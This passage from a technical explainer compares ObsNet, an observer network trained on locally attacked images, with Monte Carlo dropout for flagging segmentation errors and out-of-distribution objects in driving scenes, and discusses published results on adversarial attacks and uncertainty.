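Here $-\log p$ stands for the average over the pixels. Where the target network is right, $c$ equals $y$, so lowering the predicted class's probability has the same effect as the original formula. Where the network is already wrong, lowering that probability may push the label back to the correct one. This should matter little, because such pixels are rare in the training images.

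Besnier and colleagues chose FGSM because it is well known and easy to use. They wanted to imitate unknown objects, so they considered the location and shape of the attack more important than the method. This reasoning is weaker when the goal is to detect attacks, because an observer trained only on single FGSM steps may depend on the particular pattern they leave in the activations.

On StreetHazards and BDD Anomaly, the step size $\varepsilon$ was 0.001, or about a quarter of a brightness level. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so these attacks exist only inside the training program, which can use fractional brightness levels.

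If the step is too small, the target network may still label every pixel correctly after the attack, leaving no new errors for the observer to learn from. A very large step produces coarse, obvious noise, and the observer might learn to recognise the noise itself. Performance does not seem very sensitive to the choice, however. A step of 0.02 gave the lowest FPR95 of those Besnier and colleagues tried on CamVid OOD, and they describe performance at large steps as still reasonable.

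### Labelling the pixels and computing the loss

After the attack, the program runs the target network on the altered image and compares the new label map with the human labels. Each pixel gets the training label 1 if the new map is wrong there and 0 if it is right. The observer receives the altered image and the target network's activations from this run.

The program has to attack the image before it computes the training labels. If it computes them on the clean image instead, every pixel that the network gets wrong only because of the attack is labeled correct, and the observer learns to give low scores to the errors it should mark.

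The training label marks whether a pixel's predicted label is wrong, not whether the pixel was attacked. A pixel inside the shape that keeps its correct predicted label has a training label of 0, and the observer's loss rises if it gives that pixel a high score. Such pixels may be common, since a single FGSM step of 0.02 left most predicted labels unchanged in Sharawy and colleagues' rough test. Training thus teaches the observer to ignore tampering that doesn't change the predicted labels.

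Using the mask $\Omega(x)$ itself as the training label would produce a detector for tampering. The detector would learn nothing from the target network's ordinary mistakes, so nothing in its training would lead it to flag an animal on the road. It would also learn to classify errors that an attack causes outside the attacked region as normal.

For the training itself, Besnier and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction. With an extra weight on errors, the loss for one pixel is

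$$\ell = -w\,e\,\log o \;-\; (1-e)\,\log(1-o)$$

where $o$ is the observer's output, $e$ is the training label and $w$ is the error weight. The main paper gives the formula without $w$, and the supplement sets $w$ to 2 on CamVid and 3 on the other two collections because errors are rare.

If the weight is 2 and the observer outputs 0.3 for a pixel, the loss is $-2 \log 0.3 = 2.41$ when the target network is wrong at that pixel and $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$ when it is right. The table shows both cases among five invented pixels from one altered image.

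| Pixel | Inside the shape? | Correct label | Target network's label | Training label | Observer's output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | road | pavement | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| B | yes | road | road | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| C | no | car | road | 1 | 0.3 | 2.41 |
| D | no | car | car | 0 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| E | no | pole | building | 1 | 0.5 | 1.39 |

The target network still labels pixel B correctly after the attack, so the observer's fairly high score there is a mistake. The attack changed the label of pixel C from outside the shape, while pixel E is an error that the target network also makes on the clean image. Training treats C and E alike, so the trained observer can't tell them apart.

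The supplement describes the weight as applying to "positive examples", meaning errors, but a passage in the main paper uses "positive" for correct predictions. An implementer who follows that passage would put the weight on correct pixels and worsen the effect of the shortage of errors.

The weight also changes the meaning of the output. Suppose that, among pixels that look the same to the observer, a share $q$ is wrong. Its average loss on them is lowest at

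$$o^* = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $q = 0.3$, the best output is 0.46 for a weight of 2 and 0.56 for a weight of 3. The observer's score is therefore higher than the error probability given by the equation at the start of this section. The weight doesn't directly worsen FPR95 or AUROC, because the pixels keep the same order when ranked by score. Computing $q = o / (o + w(1-o))$ recovers the probability.

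Even the corrected value reflects how often the target network failed during training, when attacks made errors more common than in ordinary driving. The observer trained on attacks ranked the pixels better than the one trained without them, but its scores were less reliable as probabilities. Its adaptive calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy, was 0.446 on CamVid OOD, compared with 0.396 for the other observer. The higher error is consistent with the more frequent failures during training, but the measurements don't isolate the cause.

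### Settings and training cost

Besnier and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train each observer for at most 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. They stopped early if the observer no longer improved, and they halved the learning rate at epochs 25 and 45. They varied the images further with random crops and horizontal flips.

| Setting | CamVid | StreetHazards | BDD Anomaly |
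|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 367 | 5,125 | 6,688 |
| Images per batch | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Attack variant | lower the predicted class | raise a random other class | raise a random other class |
| Step size | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Error weight | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The list doesn't include the size of the random shapes, so a builder has to find it in the code or choose it. Very small shapes produce few errors, while very large ones come close to an attack on the whole image, which worked much less well in the tests described below.

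The training command for CamVid in Besnier and colleagues' code repository uses different settings from the paper. It sets the step to 0.025 and the learning rate to 0.2, four times the paper's rate. The different step probably matters little, because the observer tolerated larger steps well, but the higher learning rate could well change the result. The commands for StreetHazards and BDD Anomaly match the paper. The paper lists plain binary cross-entropy as the loss, but according to the repository, its loss file contains a focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that reduces the influence of easy examples. Anyone reproducing the published figures should check which loss the program uses.

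Training the observer takes fairly little compute. On CamVid, 367 images in batches of 8 make 46 batches per epoch, so 50 epochs take at most 2,300 updates. Each update requires a forward and a backward pass through the target network to compute the attack, another forward pass on the attacked image, and a normal training step for the observer. This is roughly twice the work of an ordinary training step, compared with about eight times for adversarial training with seven-step attacks. But the builder has to retrain the observer whenever the target network changes, because an updated network has different activations and makes different errors.

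### Why the error map can show where the labels are wrong

An error map helps locate an attack only if high scores appear in the attacked part of the image. The activations are the first of several design features that make this possible.

A convolutional network computes each activation from a limited neighbourhood in the previous layer, so activations near the upper left of a feature map depend mainly on the upper left of the image. If an encoder halves the height and width five times, an image of 1024 by 2048 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 64 positions, each corresponding to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Each position also draws on pixels outside its block, so it gives only an approximate location. Feature maps from earlier layers have finer grids, and the camera image has full resolution. An observer that received only the average of each feature map would lose this location information.

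The labels and the loss also apply to each pixel separately, so the loss is lowest when the observer's scores are high only at the pixels the target network gets wrong. If the observer raised its scores across the whole image in response to an attack, its loss would rise at every pixel that the target network still classifies correctly.

The observer needs training images on which the target network makes enough errors. If the target network labels 98% of the training pixels correctly, an observer that gives every pixel a low error score is right 98% of the time, and the few errors it could learn from are mostly at object boundaries. Attacking the images produces as many more errors as the builder wants, including some in the middle of roads and cars.

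ConfidNet is trained without attacks, using only the errors that occur naturally, to predict the probability that the target network assigns to the correct class. When Besnier and colleagues tested it on BDD Anomaly with SegNet as the target network, its FPR95 was 61.6, slightly better than the 63.5 they got from the softmax probabilities alone. With the more accurate DeepLabv3+, ConfidNet did worse than the softmax probabilities, scoring 64.5 against 60.3. Besnier and colleagues explain that a more accurate network leaves fewer errors to learn from. ObsNet, which is trained on attacks, still did better than both with DeepLabv3+, scoring 58.8.

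The effect of the attacks on ObsNet itself varied between the collections:

| Collection | FPR95 without attacks | FPR95 with attacks | AUROC without attacks | AUROC with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD | 54.2 | 44.6 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| StreetHazards | 50.1 | 44.7 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| BDD Anomaly | 62.4 | 60.3 | 81.7 | 82.8 |

On CamVid OOD, the observer outperformed MC dropout, which had an FPR95 of 49.3, only when it was trained on attacked images. The attacks helped only a little on BDD Anomaly, where the OOD objects are real motorcycles and trains. This may be because the pasted animals in CamVid OOD resemble attacked shapes more closely, since both are patches that don't belong in the scene.

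The attacked region also mattered. Besnier and colleagues compared five kinds of region on CamVid OOD, using both variants of the attack. The table gives the FPR95 scores. The observer trained without attacks scored 54.2.

| Attacked region | Lower the predicted class | Raise a random other class |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| Scattered single pixels | 61.1 | 54.2 |
| All pixels of one class | 45.6 | 46.8 |
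| Square | 47.4 | 45.5 |
| Random shape | 44.6 | 44.6 |

The main paper prints only the right-hand column, so readers will find 45.5 for squares there and not 47.4.

Training the observer on attacks that alter the whole image barely helped. Errors can appear anywhere in such an image, and no part remains unaltered for comparison. The observer can lower its loss somewhat by recognising that the whole image has changed, but this does not help it find a single strange object. A local attack leaves altered and unaltered areas side by side in the same image, and the observer lowers its loss by telling them apart wherever the labels have changed.

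Attacking scattered pixels to lower the predicted class's score gave even worse results than training the observer without attacks. Perhaps isolated changes rarely altered the predicted label, so the observer mostly learned that small disturbances are harmless. Besnier and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The differences between the three compact regions are less convincing. The table gives one figure per setting and doesn't show how much the result would vary if the observer were trained again. Switching the attack variant moved the result for squares by 1.9 points and for scattered pixels by 6.9, so the lead of 1.0 or 2.2 points that random shapes have over regions of a single class could be chance. AUROC ranged only from 89.2 to 90.9 across all ten settings. The animals appear only in the test images, so if Besnier and colleagues chose the region and step size by these results,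 they tuned the observer on the images they later used to compare it with other methods. That would make the published 44.6 somewhat optimistic.

These tests, like those of the architecture, measure OOD detection. A random shape may well be the best stand-in for an animal, but training on squares might work better for someone who expects attackers to use square patches. The table doesn't show whether it would, since none of the test images contain an attack.

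A local attack is also an imperfect substitute for pictures of real unknown objects. The repository of Besnier and colleagues includes a comparison of 14 anomaly detectors. ObsNet had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, 75.4%, of the ten that did not train on OOD images. Two of the four that trained on OOD images, DenseHybrid and Maximized Entropy, reached 78.0% and 85.5%. Their FPR95 was much lower, at 9.8 and 15.0 compared with ObsNet's 26.7.

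In the 2022 paper, Besnier and colleagues report that even a well-trained observer's error map has high scores at most boundaries between classes and on small and distant objects. A picture of a crowd has so many boundaries that its average score is higher than that of a picture with one OOD object in the middle of a road. According to the supplement of the earlier paper, these high scores mostly reflect the target network's real errors and should become less common as target networks improve.

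To get a cleaner map, the 2022 paper adds another network that outlines individual objects without naming them. Scores outside the outlines are discarded, and each object $i$ gets the average of the scores inside its outline:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{h,w} u^{(h,w)}\, m_i^{(h,w)}$$

Here $u$ is the observer's error map, $m_i$ is a mask that is 1 inside the object's outline, and $M_i$ is the number of pixels inside that outline. On CamVid OOD, counting only the animals' pixels as positives, this filtering lowered the FPR95 from 40.5 to 8.7 when the extra network was trained to outline objects on a large collection of everyday photographs. The FPR95 was 31.3 when the extra network was trained only on street scenes.

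This filter works for animals because they have outlines. An attack on a stretch of road doesn't create an object, so the filter could delete the scores that reveal the attack. For attack detection, it is safer to keep the unfiltered map and accept the noise at the boundaries.

### The cost of running the observer

The attacks are used only during training. On the road, the target network processes each camera image as usual, and the observer then runs one forward pass. Detection requires no gradients or repeated passes. Because the two networks are about the same size, adding the observer roughly doubles the computation and memory the networks need. The target network's feature maps also have to stay in memory until the observer has used them.

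Besnier and colleagues found that 50-pass MC dropout took 21 times as long as ObsNet on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. ObsNet uses two passes instead of 50, which would suggest a factor of 25, so the measured figure is about what one would expect after some overhead for the connections.

Doubling the computation is still a burden for a vehicle. If ICNet, the network in Bär and colleagues' experiments, shared its graphics card with an observer of the same size, the pair would process only nine or ten images a second, about half of what a camera delivers. Besnier and colleagues concede that the overhead is not ideal for real-time use. A second processor would restore the frame rate by letting the observer work on one image while the target network starts on the next, but each error map would still arrive one pass later than its label map.

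## Running Monte Carlo dropout and why it stays confident under attack

MC dropout needs a target network that contains dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units at every training step so that the network doesn't depend on just a few of them. Dropout normally stops when training ends, but MC dropout keeps using it afterward.

### The procedure

For each image, the program does the following:

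1. It puts the network in evaluation mode but leaves the dropout layers on.
2. It runs the image through the network $T$ times and draws a new random selection of units each time.
3. At every pixel, it averages the $T$ softmax outputs class by class.
4. It computes the entropy of these averages and uses it as the pixel's uncertainty score.

If $p_t(c)$ is the probability that run $t$ gives to class $c$ at some pixel, the score is

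$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p(c)\,\log \bar p(c), \qquad \bar p(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(c)$$

This is the predictive entropy. It is 0 when the average gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. For the 12 classes of CamVid, the maximum is 2.48 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Besnier and colleagues computed this score from 50 runs in all their ObsNet tests.

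The first step keeps the batch normalisation layers out of training mode, in which they would rescale the activations with statistics from the test images.

In theory, a dropout layer should follow every hidden layer. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, found that this made DeepLabv3+ prohibitively slow to train, so they used only four dropout layers, all in the middle of the network, each switching off half of its units. They relied on a hypothesis from earlier work on SegNet that the simple features in the early layers are much the same in every plausible version of a network. This placement also lets the program run the layers before the first dropout layer once and reuse the result.

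In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) instead added dropout after every convolutional layer of a DeepLabv3+ they had already trained, and used only five runs. They also tried a version that requires less computation, which runs the network once on each of several consecutive camera frames and compares the outputs. Movement between frames also makes the outputs differ, which limits how many frames can be combined.

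In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani offered a justification for measuring uncertainty by randomly deleting units. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The distribution after training, called the posterior, gives more probability to weights that explain the training data well, and an ideal prediction averages over all of them. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani argued that ordinary training with dropout fits a simple substitute for the posterior, the distribution obtained by deleting random units from one learned set of weights. Each run then samples one plausible network. The samples should agree when the training images are enough to determine the label, and differ otherwise.

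Researchers still disagree about how well MC dropout substitutes for Bayesian inference. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) cites earlier objections to calling the method Bayesian, as well as findings that its results depend strongly on the dropout rate and compare badly with true posteriors. The paper also compares MC dropout with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks in its own experiments, and likewise finds MC dropout's uncertainty estimates unreliable.

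### Splitting the entropy

A pixel can have high predictive entropy for two different reasons. Every run may be unsure, or the runs may each be sure of different classes. The following identity separates the two:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) + I$$

The sum is the average entropy of the individual runs. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information, which comes from disagreement between the runs. In the Bayesian reading, it measures how much one would learn about the network's weights from the right label. Researchers often call it epistemic uncertainty, meaning that more training data could reduce it. They call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input itself, such as a pixel that could be either pavement or road.

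The table gives an invented example with two pixels, two classes and four runs. An attack has misled the network at one pixel, and the probabilities in that row are for the wrong class. The other pixel lies on an ordinary boundary between two objects.

| Pixel | Probability of one class in four runs | Average probability | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
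| Attacked | 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.002 |
| Boundary | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.527 | 0.161 |

With two classes, the entropy can't exceed 0.693, so the boundary pixel is close to maximum uncertainty. An alarm threshold of 0.3 would flag it but miss the attacked pixel, which is certainly misclassified. Using mutual information instead doesn't help, because the predictions for the attacked pixel barely vary between runs.

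If all four runs had given the boundary pixel 0.55, its predictive entropy would still be 0.688, but its mutual information would be zero. One run with a different result would be enough to reveal the attack. If the last run had given the wrong class 0.04 instead of 0.96, the predictive entropy would have been 0.578 and the mutual information 0.428. MC dropout can therefore detect a confident error only if the attack fails on some of the runs.

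### Why the runs can agree on a wrong label

In the supplement to the ObsNet paper, Besnier and colleagues describe MC dropout as overconfident under attack, although it came second of the six methods they scored on attacked images. They don't explain the overconfidence. The explanations below are plausible, but nobody has tested them on their network.

Monte Carlo dropout probably stays confident under attack partly because its runs share weights. With a dropout rate of one half, about half the units that are on in one run are also on in the next, with the same weights. Every layer before the first dropout layer computes the same activations in every run. If the attack has made a stretch of road look like a building by that point, all the runs start from the same misleading features. Goodfellow and colleagues' attacks on digits often transferred to a separately trained network, so they would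 very likely also transfer between runs of a single network.

Another likely cause is that dropout varies the weights but not the input, and never compares the image with the training images. The uncertainty score rises on an unfamiliar image only if the randomly thinned networks give different outputs for it. Training makes this somewhat less likely, because it rewards the network for giving the right label whichever units are missing. The outputs therefore come to agree on familiar images, and may also agree on unfamiliar ones.

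Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that an attacker who raises the probability of a wrong class also tends to lower the predictive entropy. Neither term on the right of the identity above can be negative, so mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. An attack that makes the averaged output very confident therefore leaves both scores low, even if it doesn't target mutual information.

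This argument works better for strong attacks than for weak ones. Suppose an attack lowers a pixel's probability of being road from 0.98 to 0.02 in favour of pavement. The probability passes through 0.5, where entropy is highest. A single FGSM step may leave many pixels near 0.5, while an attack with many steps can push them to a confident wrong prediction.

### Tests on attacked classifiers

Smith and Gal tested MC dropout on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network trained on a large photo collection and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. They used 20 runs per image to tell attacked images from a mixture of clean and randomly noisy ones. The only dropout is near the end of the network, so nearly all the computation is the same in every run. The table gives their AUROC, where 50% is chance, at the smaller of two attack sizes. The basic iterative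 method and the momentum iterative method are many-step versions of the fast gradient method.

| Attack on the MC dropout network | Share of labels changed | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 56.3 | 42.6 | 55.7 |
| Basic iterative method | 90.0 | 7.1 | 72.8 |
| Momentum iterative method | 91.7 | 4.8 | 65.7 |

An AUROC of 7.1% means that the attacked image had the lower entropy in 93% of pairs. Flagging low entropy instead would have scored 92.9%, but that rule is useless on a street scene because the network is rightly confident about most pixels. Smith and Gal concluded that mutual information was the only useful score they tried. They suggested that entropy did badly because the network found many ordinary images of cats and dogs ambiguous.

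In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined Smith and Gal's code and found three errors that overturned that conclusion. Statistics of the test batch leaked into the network, the batch normalisation mistake described above. The program cropped the noisy images wrongly. It also applied softmax twice when computing the attack, which distorts the gradient. For example, a second softmax turns probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 into 0.72 and 0.28. As a result of these errors, the network accepted the noisy images and rejected both clean and attacked ones, which made detection look better than it was. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. The entropy column comes from the same code, so its very low figures are as unreliable as the encouraging ones beside them.

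Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). An attack on a randomised network has to work on the average of many runs, so they computed each step as

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}(x)], y)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}(x)]$ is the average output over ten runs. PGD repeated this for 40 steps. If the runs were different enough, no single change to the image could mislead them all. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the MC dropout network fell from 94.1% to 26.5% after one step and to 4.2% after 40, and an ordinary network did about as badly.

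For detection, they mixed clean and attacked images half and half, rejected the most uncertain images, and measured accuracy on the rest. They averaged this accuracy over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If every attack succeeds, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always rejects clean images first 12.5%. The table compares MC dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which needs far more computation but samples the weights from the posterior much more accurately.

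| Images | Method | One FGSM step | 40 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MC dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 |
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 |
| FashionMNIST | MC dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 |

The PGD attack in this table was optimized only to change the predicted label. MC dropout still scored far below 50%, so the network was generally more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones. This fits Smith and Gal's argument about the attacker's objective. Adding 40 more attack steps aimed at lowering the uncertainty made little difference on MNIST and reduced the score on CIFAR-10 to 19.7%.

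The comparison with HMC comes closest to testing the shared-weights explanation. HMC's samples don't all come from one set of weights with units removed, and it did much better than MC dropout under PGD, though its score on FashionMNIST was still slightly below chance. More varied weights seem to help without solving the problem. The comparison covers only a network of about 100,000 weights, because HMC is too slow for larger ones.

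To get variety with less computation, Smith and Gal had proposed training several dropout networks from different starting weights and pooling their runs. On digits, this reduced the number of nonsense images that the networks classified confidently. However, an ensemble of three separately trained networks did worse than MC dropout on Besnier and colleagues' attacked street images, so training networks separately doesn't guarantee an improvement either, though three networks may be too few.

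The nonsense images are relevant to the other explanation, that dropout has no way to check the input. Smith and Gal trained an autoencoder to map digit images to points on a plane and back. They then generated images from points all over the plane, without attacking them, and measured the dropout network's uncertainty on each. The results were sensible near real digits, but further away they found "holes", regions where the images look like nothing in particular but the network is very confident. It labelled one of these shapes a 2. Smith and Gal attribute the holes to the crudeness of dropout, which samples only the neighbourhood of one good set of weights.

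Other ways of randomising weights can have the same weakness. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) compared several methods on inputs with different amounts of noise. The uncertainty estimates from Flipout, which draws random weights from a learned distribution, barely changed as the inputs got noisier, while those from ensembles changed most. Noise is much milder than an attack, and if a method doesn't respond to noise, there is little reason to expect it to respond to a carefully computed change.

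An attacker can also target the uncertainty directly. Feng and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and used PGD to alter images unlike its training images so that they would be classed as familiar. The MC dropout score for separating familiar from unfamiliar images fell from 77.5% to 15.3%. On the road, this would correspond to hiding an unknown object from the monitor. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested attacks that lower or raise entropy on a related type of Bayesian network. Lowering it for unfamiliar images was harder than raising it for familiar ones, although stronger attacks achieved both. An attacker could raise entropy to trigger false alarms, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes an attack that maximises predictive entropy among its standard tests.

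*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) argues that Bayesian networks can in theory resist attack, because with unlimited data, averaging over the true posterior makes the gradients an attacker needs vanish. It also reported that HMC networks kept about 96% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM and 97% under PGD. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attacks, accuracy fell to 11.6% and 2.2%. They don't dispute the theory, but no real network has unlimited data or an exact posterior, and MC dropout is further from both than HMC.

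### Where dropout uncertainty does rise

Dropout uncertainty has helped detect attacks well in some earlier studies. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each image 50 times with dropout and measured the variance of the outputs. They used logistic regression to combine this variance with a density estimate, which measures how close the image's activations are to those of training images with the same predicted label. The combined score separated attacked images from clean and noisy ones with an AUROC between 85 and 93% on several standard image collections. The tests included many-step attacks as well as FGSM.

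This evidence supports the combination more than dropout on its own. A logistic regression also has to learn from examples of attacked and unattacked images, so the detector had some of the training that Besnier and colleagues give their observer. MC dropout in the ObsNet tests had no such training, and it used the entropy of the average prediction instead of the variance.

Smith and Gal show how Feinman and colleagues' variance relates to mutual information. Replacing $\log p$ by the rough approximation $p - 1$ gives

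$$I \approx \sum_c \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(c)^2 - \bar p(c)^2\right)$$

which is the variance of the probabilities, summed over the classes. For the boundary pixel above, this gives 0.145, close to the exact mutual information of 0.161. The attacked pixel gets less than 0.001. The variance would miss it too.

Feinman and colleagues described three cases. If an attacked image lies far from all training images of the wrong class, the density estimate can reveal it. If it lies close to the boundary between the right and wrong classes, dropout uncertainty should be high. Detection is hard when the image lies near the wrong class and well away from the boundary, and strong attacks tend to push images there.

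Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked ten detection methods in 2017, including Feinman's, which uses dropout uncertainty. Smith and Gal describe Feinman's method as the partial exception among the failures, while Feng and colleagues say that Carlini and Wagner broke it. Both descriptions can be true if the detector was harder to defeat than the others but still not secure.

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, also found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about attacked images, much as they were about random noise. Feng and colleagues object that this study used only weak FGSM attacks on MNIST. Their own table fits this objection. Under a single FGSM step, attacked images were no less uncertain than clean ones, and rejecting uncertain images improved accuracy. Some CIFAR-10 images kept the right label after FGSM, and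 with those taken into account, a random detector would have scored about 60%, compared with 77.0% for MC dropout.

Besnier and colleagues also use a single FGSM step to attack their test images. On classifiers, MC dropout handles this kind of attack best, which may be why it came second in their test despite its overconfidence. It would probably do worse against a many-step attack.

One newer result does not fit this division. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tested attacks on a network that recognises landmines and unexploded ordnance. One clean image had an uncertainty of 0.222, and the score rose considerably when FGSM or PGD changed the label. PGD raised it more than FGSM, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found. The paper reports scores for sample images rather than detection rates, so the results show that uncertainty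 can rise under a many-step attack, but not how often.

*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) comes closer to driving. It fed false LiDAR points to an MC dropout network trained only on genuine data, and the uncertainty in its map clearly rose. But the false points were spread evenly over the plane, not computed to make this network confident, so they were closer to a strange object or random noise than to FGSM.

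MC dropout works best on ordinary changes of scene. Vogt and colleagues trained a network on upright digits, then rotated the test digits up to 90 degrees in five-degree steps. The network's accuracy fell by over 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%. Their dropout uncertainty tracked the errors much better, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They also used this uncertainty to monitor segmentation networks as real street scenes changed from day to night or from clear weather to rain and snow.

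Their score counts how many runs vote for each class:

$$u = 1 - \frac{e^{v_{\max}/n}}{\sum_c e^{v_c/n}}$$

Here $v_c$ is the number of runs that choose class $c$, $v_{\max}$ is the largest $v_c$, and $n$ is the number of runs. The sum covers only classes with at least one vote. The boundary pixel in the example gets two votes for each class and a score of 0.5. The attacked pixel gets four votes for one wrong class and a score of 0. A rotated digit or a dark street can split the votes because nobody chose the change to push every run toward the same class.

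### The glare experiment

A natural disturbance can still make MC dropout fail. In a study at the image processing conference ICIP 2021, Besnier and colleagues added artificial sun glare to CamVid images by greatly brightening an ellipse of random size and position. The target network was the same type of Bayesian SegNet they later used for ObsNet.

Unlike ObsNet, the observer in this study outputs a second set of class probabilities. The uncertainty score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far these probabilities are from the target network's. In training, the target network runs on the same image with and without glare. Where the two outputs are similar, the observer learns to copy the target network, and where they differ by more than a threshold, it learns to give a different output. For uncertainty in images without glare, the average of 50 dropout runs replaces the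 clean-image output. This version is self-supervised because its training signal comes from the target network's own outputs. Another version uses human labels instead.

The main measure is recall at 95% precision, where higher is better. The study defines recall as the share of predictions that the system can accept as certain, and precision is the share of those accepted predictions that are correct.

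| Method | Trained on | Recall without glare | Recall under glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 50 runs | – | 88.2 | 0.1 |
| MC dropout, 2 runs | – | 85.9 | 0.0 |
| Softmax probability | – | 81.0 | 1.0 |
| Test-time augmentation, 50 runs | – | – | 44.7 |
| Self-supervised observer | glare | 87.3 | 68.4 |
| Self-supervised observer | patches | – | 46.7 |
| Observer with human labels | glare | 89.3 | 79.4 |
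| Observer with human labels | patches | – | 54.5 |

Without glare, MC dropout was slightly better than the self-supervised observer. Under glare, practically no threshold gave a set of accepted pixels that was 95% correct, because too many of the lowest-entropy pixels were wrong. Increasing the number of runs from 2 to 50 made no real difference.

A recall of 0.1 somewhat exaggerates the collapse, because it depends entirely on the most confident pixels, and a moderate number of errors among them is enough to bring it close to zero. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, fell from 97.9 to 83.9 for MC dropout. The self-supervised observer trained on glare scored 95.3, and the softmax probability from a single run scored 90.5. MC dropout still did worse than both, and averaging its runs had made the scores less useful than those of a single run.

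The third measure is the share of images in which more than 75% of the predictions count as safe. MC dropout reached 18.9% under glare, compared with 15.1% for the self-supervised observer trained on patches. This is hard to reconcile with its recall, because a system that accepted only 0.1% of all pixels couldn't accept three quarters of the pixels in nearly a fifth of the images. The two figures must therefore come from different thresholds.

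Besnier and colleagues say the failure is expected because MC dropout isn't designed to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input. That can't be the whole reason, because predictive entropy includes the average entropy of the runs, which would have risen if the individual runs had given uncertain predictions for the bright ellipse. Evidently their predictions there were often confident. The target network's training images also contained no glare, and under the Bayesian interpretation, an unfamiliar input should make the runs' predictions differ.

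The experiment tested glare rather than an attack computed from the network's gradients, so it doesn't estimate how MC dropout would score on an attacked image. It does show that the runs can all be wrong with high confidence over a whole region even without an attack.

The result for test-time augmentation supports the idea that Monte Carlo dropout stays confident partly because it varies only the weights. Test-time augmentation keeps the weights fixed and slightly changes the image before each run, for instance its colours or geometry. Without training on glare, it reached a recall of 44.7, though its advantage over the softmax probability on the broader measure was small, at 91.7 compared with 90.5.

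The observer scored 68.4 after training on the same kind of glare used in the test, so that score is a poor guide to how it would handle unforeseen disturbances. The observer trained on random patches is a better comparison with MC dropout, since neither had seen glare. It scored 46.7, far above MC dropout's 0.1 but only two points above test-time augmentation, which used no observer.

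## Comparing the two on attacked street images

Besnier and colleagues compared the two methods on attacked images in 2021, in the supplement to the ObsNet paper. MC dropout scored almost the same on attacked images as on ordinary ones, despite doing very badly under glare. ObsNet scored much higher than MC dropout, largely because it did better on attacked images than on ordinary ones.

### The test and its results

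Each of CamVid's 233 test images was attacked with FGSM inside a randomly chosen square. Six methods then scored every pixel for how likely the target network was to have mislabeled it. The supplement reports how well those scores separate the network's wrong labels from its right ones, both with the attack and without it.

| Method | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack |
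|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObsNet | 47.7 | 42.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| MC dropout, 50 runs | 52.5 | 52.8 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| ConfidNet | 52.2 | 58.4 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| Gaussian perturbation | 60.2 | 61.8 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 55.3 | 63.9 | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Softmax probability | 61.9 | 67.5 | 84.4 | 82.5 |

Gaussian perturbation adds random noise to the trained weights several times and combines the outputs. The deep ensemble combines three separately trained networks.

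Under attack, ObsNet's lead over MC dropout in FPR95 grew from 4.8 points to 10.7, because ObsNet improved by 5.6 points and MC dropout worsened by 0.3. MC dropout was clearly the best of the other five methods under attack, although ConfidNet was slightly ahead of it without the attack.

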